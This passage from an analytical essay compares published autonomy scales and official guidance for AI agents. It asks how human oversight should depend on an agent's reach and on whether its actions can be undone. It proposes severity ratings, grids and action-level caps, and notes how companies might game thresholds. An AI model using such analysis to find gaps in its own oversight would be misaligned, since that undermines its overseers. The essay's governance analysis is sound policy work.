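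The second agent would be at or near the top of this scale. The sandboxed one has the independence of a high level but the access of a low one, so its level depends on which of the two counts for more. Interface does use access when it discusses strict liability, which applies even to people who took reasonable care. It suggests that Level 5 agents might qualify for it because they combine open-ended access with little oversight. It also acknowledges that cars operate in a "somewhat bounded domain", so the comparison with agents is imperfect.

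*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) scores an agent's impact and oversight from its code. Impact covers the actions the agent can take and the environment it runs in. The paper scores ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source agent framework. Two of them, Dream Team and AutoGen Studio, closely resemble the test agents. Both can run any code, and both were scored as never consulting the user. But Dream Team runs in a container that shields the host computer, while AutoGen Studio can access the internet and its host computer. Only the environment score reflects this difference. Dream Team's container is still a weaker barrier than the imaginary sandbox, because AutoGen's containers can reach the internet by default.

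The clearest separation comes from Damir Safin and Dian Balta, who wrote *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*. They keep the five user roles from Feng and colleagues and add five levels of agency:

1. The model only works with text it receives.
2. The agent uses safe local tools, such as sandboxed code.
3. It can read external sources but not change them.
4. It can make external changes that are cheap to reverse, such as drafts.
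5. It can make changes that are costly to undo, such as payments and final submissions.

Both agents have autonomy level 5, but the sandboxed one has agency level 2 and the other has level 5. Safin and Balta stress that an action's reversibility does not depend on who approved it. A payment is just as hard to recover after a manager has approved it.

| Scale | Sandboxed agent | Agent with email and production access | Different ratings? |
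|---|---|---|---|
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy | A.5 | A.5 | No |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, efficacy | E.1 to E.3 | E.3 or E.4 | Usually |
| Feng and colleagues | Level 5 | Level 5 | No |
| Interface | High for independence, low for access | At or near Level 5 | Unclear |
| Cihon and colleagues, environment | Lower | Higher | Yes |
| Safin and Balta | Autonomy 5, agency 2 | Autonomy 5, agency 5 | Yes |

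A scheme that includes severity can still obscure it in the final result. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* scores autonomy, reach and reversibility separately but then assigns each agent a single risk tier. The tier alone does not show which of these factors led to it.

### What official guidance ties oversight to

Singapore launched its guidance on agents in January 2026, according to *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from its digital ministry, MDDI. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) revised the guidance in May. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes an agent's *action-space*, the "range of actions the agent can take", from its autonomy, the "degree to which an agent can decide how to act towards a goal".

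One of IMDA's illustrations comes close to the two-agent test. A programming agent that can search and read any file, but can't write files or contact external systems, has high autonomy and a small action-space. An agent that independently browses the web, writes code and installs it also has high autonomy, but its action-space is large.

IMDA then ties oversight to the action. It recommends human approval for "high-stakes actions and decisions" and for irreversible ones, such as "permanently deleting data, sending communications, making payments". It also treats reversibility as a risk factor, and warns that changes may not be "easily reversed" if they create obligations such as a contract or a sale.

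Cybersecurity agencies from five countries gave similar advice on May 1, 2026 (CISA, 2026). Their joint document, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), also recommends considering simpler solutions than agents for repetitive work. TechInformed reports that the agencies want human approval for high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions, including resetting systems and deleting critical records.

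The agencies also say organizations should begin with lower-risk tasks and expand an agent's autonomy only as their security controls mature, according to the law firm summary A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*. Until standards improve, the agencies recommend prioritizing "resilience, reversibility, and risk containment over efficiency gains", in a passage quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals.

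Under either set of advice, the second test agent could do much of its work alone but would need approval to email customers. The sandboxed agent would rarely need approval.

### Does autonomy make harm worse or only more likely?

IMDA treats risk as a combination of likelihood and impact. It lists autonomy among the factors that affect likelihood, because an agent that chooses its own steps is less predictable. Scope and reversibility affect impact.

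Other sources also link greater autonomy to greater impact. The joint guidance warns that "increased autonomy amplifies the impact of design flaws". *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for controlling access to advanced AI, argues that "autonomy multiplies the consequence of any single misuse or malfunction".

The severity of an agent's mistakes depends partly on its autonomy. Suppose an agent starts sending a wrong notice to 4,000 customers. If an employee has to approve each batch of 100, the employee may catch the mistake after the first batch, while an agent that works alone may send all 4,000. Autonomy therefore affects how much damage accumulates before somebody steps in, but it does not change the damage from a single action, such as sending one email with the full customer list attached.

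Because severity and autonomy are connected, it is easy to count autonomy twice. *Recursive Governance* asks banks to score an agent's potential harm from 1 to 10 and its autonomy from 1 to 5 before combining the scores. But its example of a 10 for harm is write access to a trading system with no human confirmation. Adding a human who confirms each trade would lower both scores, although the trading system could still lose as much money on a single bad trade. The paper requires a senior risk officer to countersign the harm score, which makes careless scoring less likely but doesn't separate harm from autonomy.

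The autonomy scale in *MAIAM* has the same problem. Level 2 agents carry out plans with human checkpoints, and Level 3 agents have delegated authority over external actions. The sandboxed agent has neither checkpoints nor external actions, so it fits neither level. *MAIAM* also has a separate axis for consequences, which assigns a higher tier to systems in fields such as aviation or mass communication.

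### Keeping roles and severity apart

The simplest answer is to have the autonomy level describe only the human's role and to publish a severity rating beside it. This is closest to the practice for cars, where automation levels name categories without ranking them and hazards are rated under other standards.

Role levels are fairly easy to compare. In the pilot by Cihon and colleagues, three raters scored the ten applications. Their agreement on human involvement was 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Their agreement on the actions an agent could take was only 0.30, partly because developers can add tools that a reader of the code may overlook. Combining the two in one scale would make the human involvement rating less reliable. However, ten applications are a small sample, and the raters worked only from code. Raters who could also inspect the agents'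 credentials might judge their actions more consistently.

A separate severity rating can also be as detailed as its users need, with distinctions that would not fit into a single number from 1 to 5. Owiredu-Ashley grades an action by its reversibility, its scope and whether it gives anyone new access, regardless of how independently the agent worked. *AURA-Eval* divides reversibility into whether the data can be restored and whether the consequences in the world can be undone.

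Separate ratings also make one kind of gaming less rewarding. A company that wants a lower autonomy level can hire somebody to click "approve" all day, but this would leave the severity rating unchanged. Feng and colleagues worry about such rubber-stamping. They compare a Level 5 agent that can earn money by itself with a Level 4 agent that needs one simple approval first. A safety test that counts only unaided success would rate the Level 4 agent as safer, although the risks are similar.

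Interface objects that potential harm is hard to quantify, so regulators use rough substitutes such as computing power or the field in which a system is used. It favors autonomy for questions of liability, which makes sense when a court wants to know who controlled an action. But the user who connected the second agent to the company's email also made a decision that determined how many people a mistake could reach. Interface recognizes part of this problem when it warns that users who expect to escape liability may deploy very autonomous agents carelessly. Some limits on potential harm, such as a cap on the number of recipients, are also easy to check.

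The main danger of separate ratings is that people will quote one and forget the other. A law aimed at "Level 5 agents" would then treat both test agents alike.

### Using a grid

A grid like Safin and Balta's makes it harder to forget the second rating, because every agent has a position on both axes. It also discourages a simple ranking, because an agent with autonomy 5 and agency 2 is neither above nor below one with autonomy 2 and agency 5.

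Engineers have two ways to make an agent safer. They can involve a person or reduce what the agent can do. Safin and Balta call one method of reducing what it can do *write staging*, in which the agent saves a change as a draft that takes effect only after a separate step. If the subscription company's agent prepares refunds as drafts instead of ordering them directly, its agency for that task falls from level 5 to level 4.

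The level falls in practice only if someone looks at the drafts. Suppose the company runs a scheduled program that pays out every draft after one minute. The agent would still appear to be at level 4, but its mistakes would reach customers' bank accounts almost as fast as before. An assessor therefore has to follow the action to its final effect, including steps that other software performs.

People may also disagree about where a tool belongs. In one of Safin and Balta's examples, an agent in a public office sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the responsible department. They put this email tool at level 4, among the reversible actions, because a colleague who receives the wrong document can correct the mistake. IMDA lists sending communications as irreversible. Both judgments are reasonable for the emails they were meant to cover, but if a company classified all email as level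 4, an agent at that level could send the company's customer list to strangers.

The grid also has no place for amounts. A $5 payment and a $5 million payment are both at agency level 5, so a regulator who relied on the grid alone would treat them alike. Adding the number of people affected and the money at risk to each position would help, but would make the diagram less tidy.

Finally, a regulator would have to decide which positions are acceptable. Safin and Balta draw curves through equally workable positions without assuming a formula for the curves. In their account, better models move the curves, so a boundary that seems sensible this year may be too strict next year. But even a better model can't unsend an email, so a rule for irreversible actions should relax more slowly than one for drafts.

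### Capping autonomy by reach and recoverability

The third answer is a rule that an agent may do less without a person when its actions can reach further or are harder to undo. The sandboxed agent could work alone, while the other would need approval to email customers or change live systems.

Some researchers who propose role-based scales already lean this way. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless an agent's efficacy is wholly contained, its capabilities are limited and it is robustly aligned, meaning it reliably pursues what people want.

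*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that write, defend and test software, sets the highest permitted level of automation by five properties of each action:

- how severe the harm is if the action is wrong
- whether and how quickly someone can undo it
- whether there is time for a competent person to review it
- whether something independent of the model can check it
- whether an attacker could influence it

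The paper considers reversibility the most important factor because it "converts an error into a cost". That is true of a file edit with a saved copy but less true of a refund, which the company may be able to recover only from customers who cooperate. If the time limit for an action is too short for anyone to review it, the only options are to automate it without individual approval or not to automate it.

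Dayos, a company that automates office software, uses a simpler cap for its internal IT requests, in a case study published by IMDA. It scores each type of request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step:

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the request with the user, with an audit of samples every two weeks |
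| 2 | 30% | Updates to accounting categories, failed connections | Diagnose the problem, then wait for an engineer's approval |
| 3 | 10% | Live software releases, security changes | Nothing |

The cap lets the agent close most requests by itself and keeps it away from the riskiest ones. But Dayos classes every Tier 1 action as fully reversible, which is doubtful. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, Dayos can change the password again, but the impostor will still know whatever they have read, and an audit two weeks later would come too late to prevent that. Dayos also puts access requests in Tier 1 and permission changes in Tier 3, although granting access often means changing a permission. The case study gives no error rates, so it shows that a company can run such a cap but not how well the cap prevents harm.

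A cap is useful to regulators because it leads to a decision. Unlike a scale that counts only human involvement, it also gives companies a reason to contain harm, since a company can let its agent work with fewer interruptions if it lowers the recipient limit or holds messages for 15 minutes.

The cap should apply to individual actions rather than whole agents. Otherwise, an agent with even one tool whose effects are irreversible would need supervision at every step. The subscription company's agent, for example, would need permission to read a bug report because it can also issue refunds. Driving levels likewise apply to the feature in use, not to the whole car.

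Any fixed threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. If agents needed approval to email more than 1,000 people, a company could run five agents with a limit of 900 each and reach 4,500 people without approval. The rule would have to add up the emails from all agents working on the same task. A company might also describe an action as reversible to avoid the cap. An assessor can test that claim by having the company undo the action on a realistic copy of its systems that includes any work others have done since the action.

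Setting a cap still requires a severity rating, so a cap complements separate ratings rather than replacing them. A cap also doesn't reduce the most harm an approved action could do, so limits on amounts and recipients have to stay in place after approval.

Feng and colleagues propose an *autonomy certificate* that could carry such a cap. It would state the highest level at which an agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment, and adding a tool could invalidate it. As they describe it, however, the independent body issuing it checks only that the agent stays at or below the claimed level, so both test agents could get a Level 5 certificate. To prevent that, the issuer would also have to check whom the agent can email and what it can change on the live servers, and refuse Level 5 if a mistake there could not be undone.
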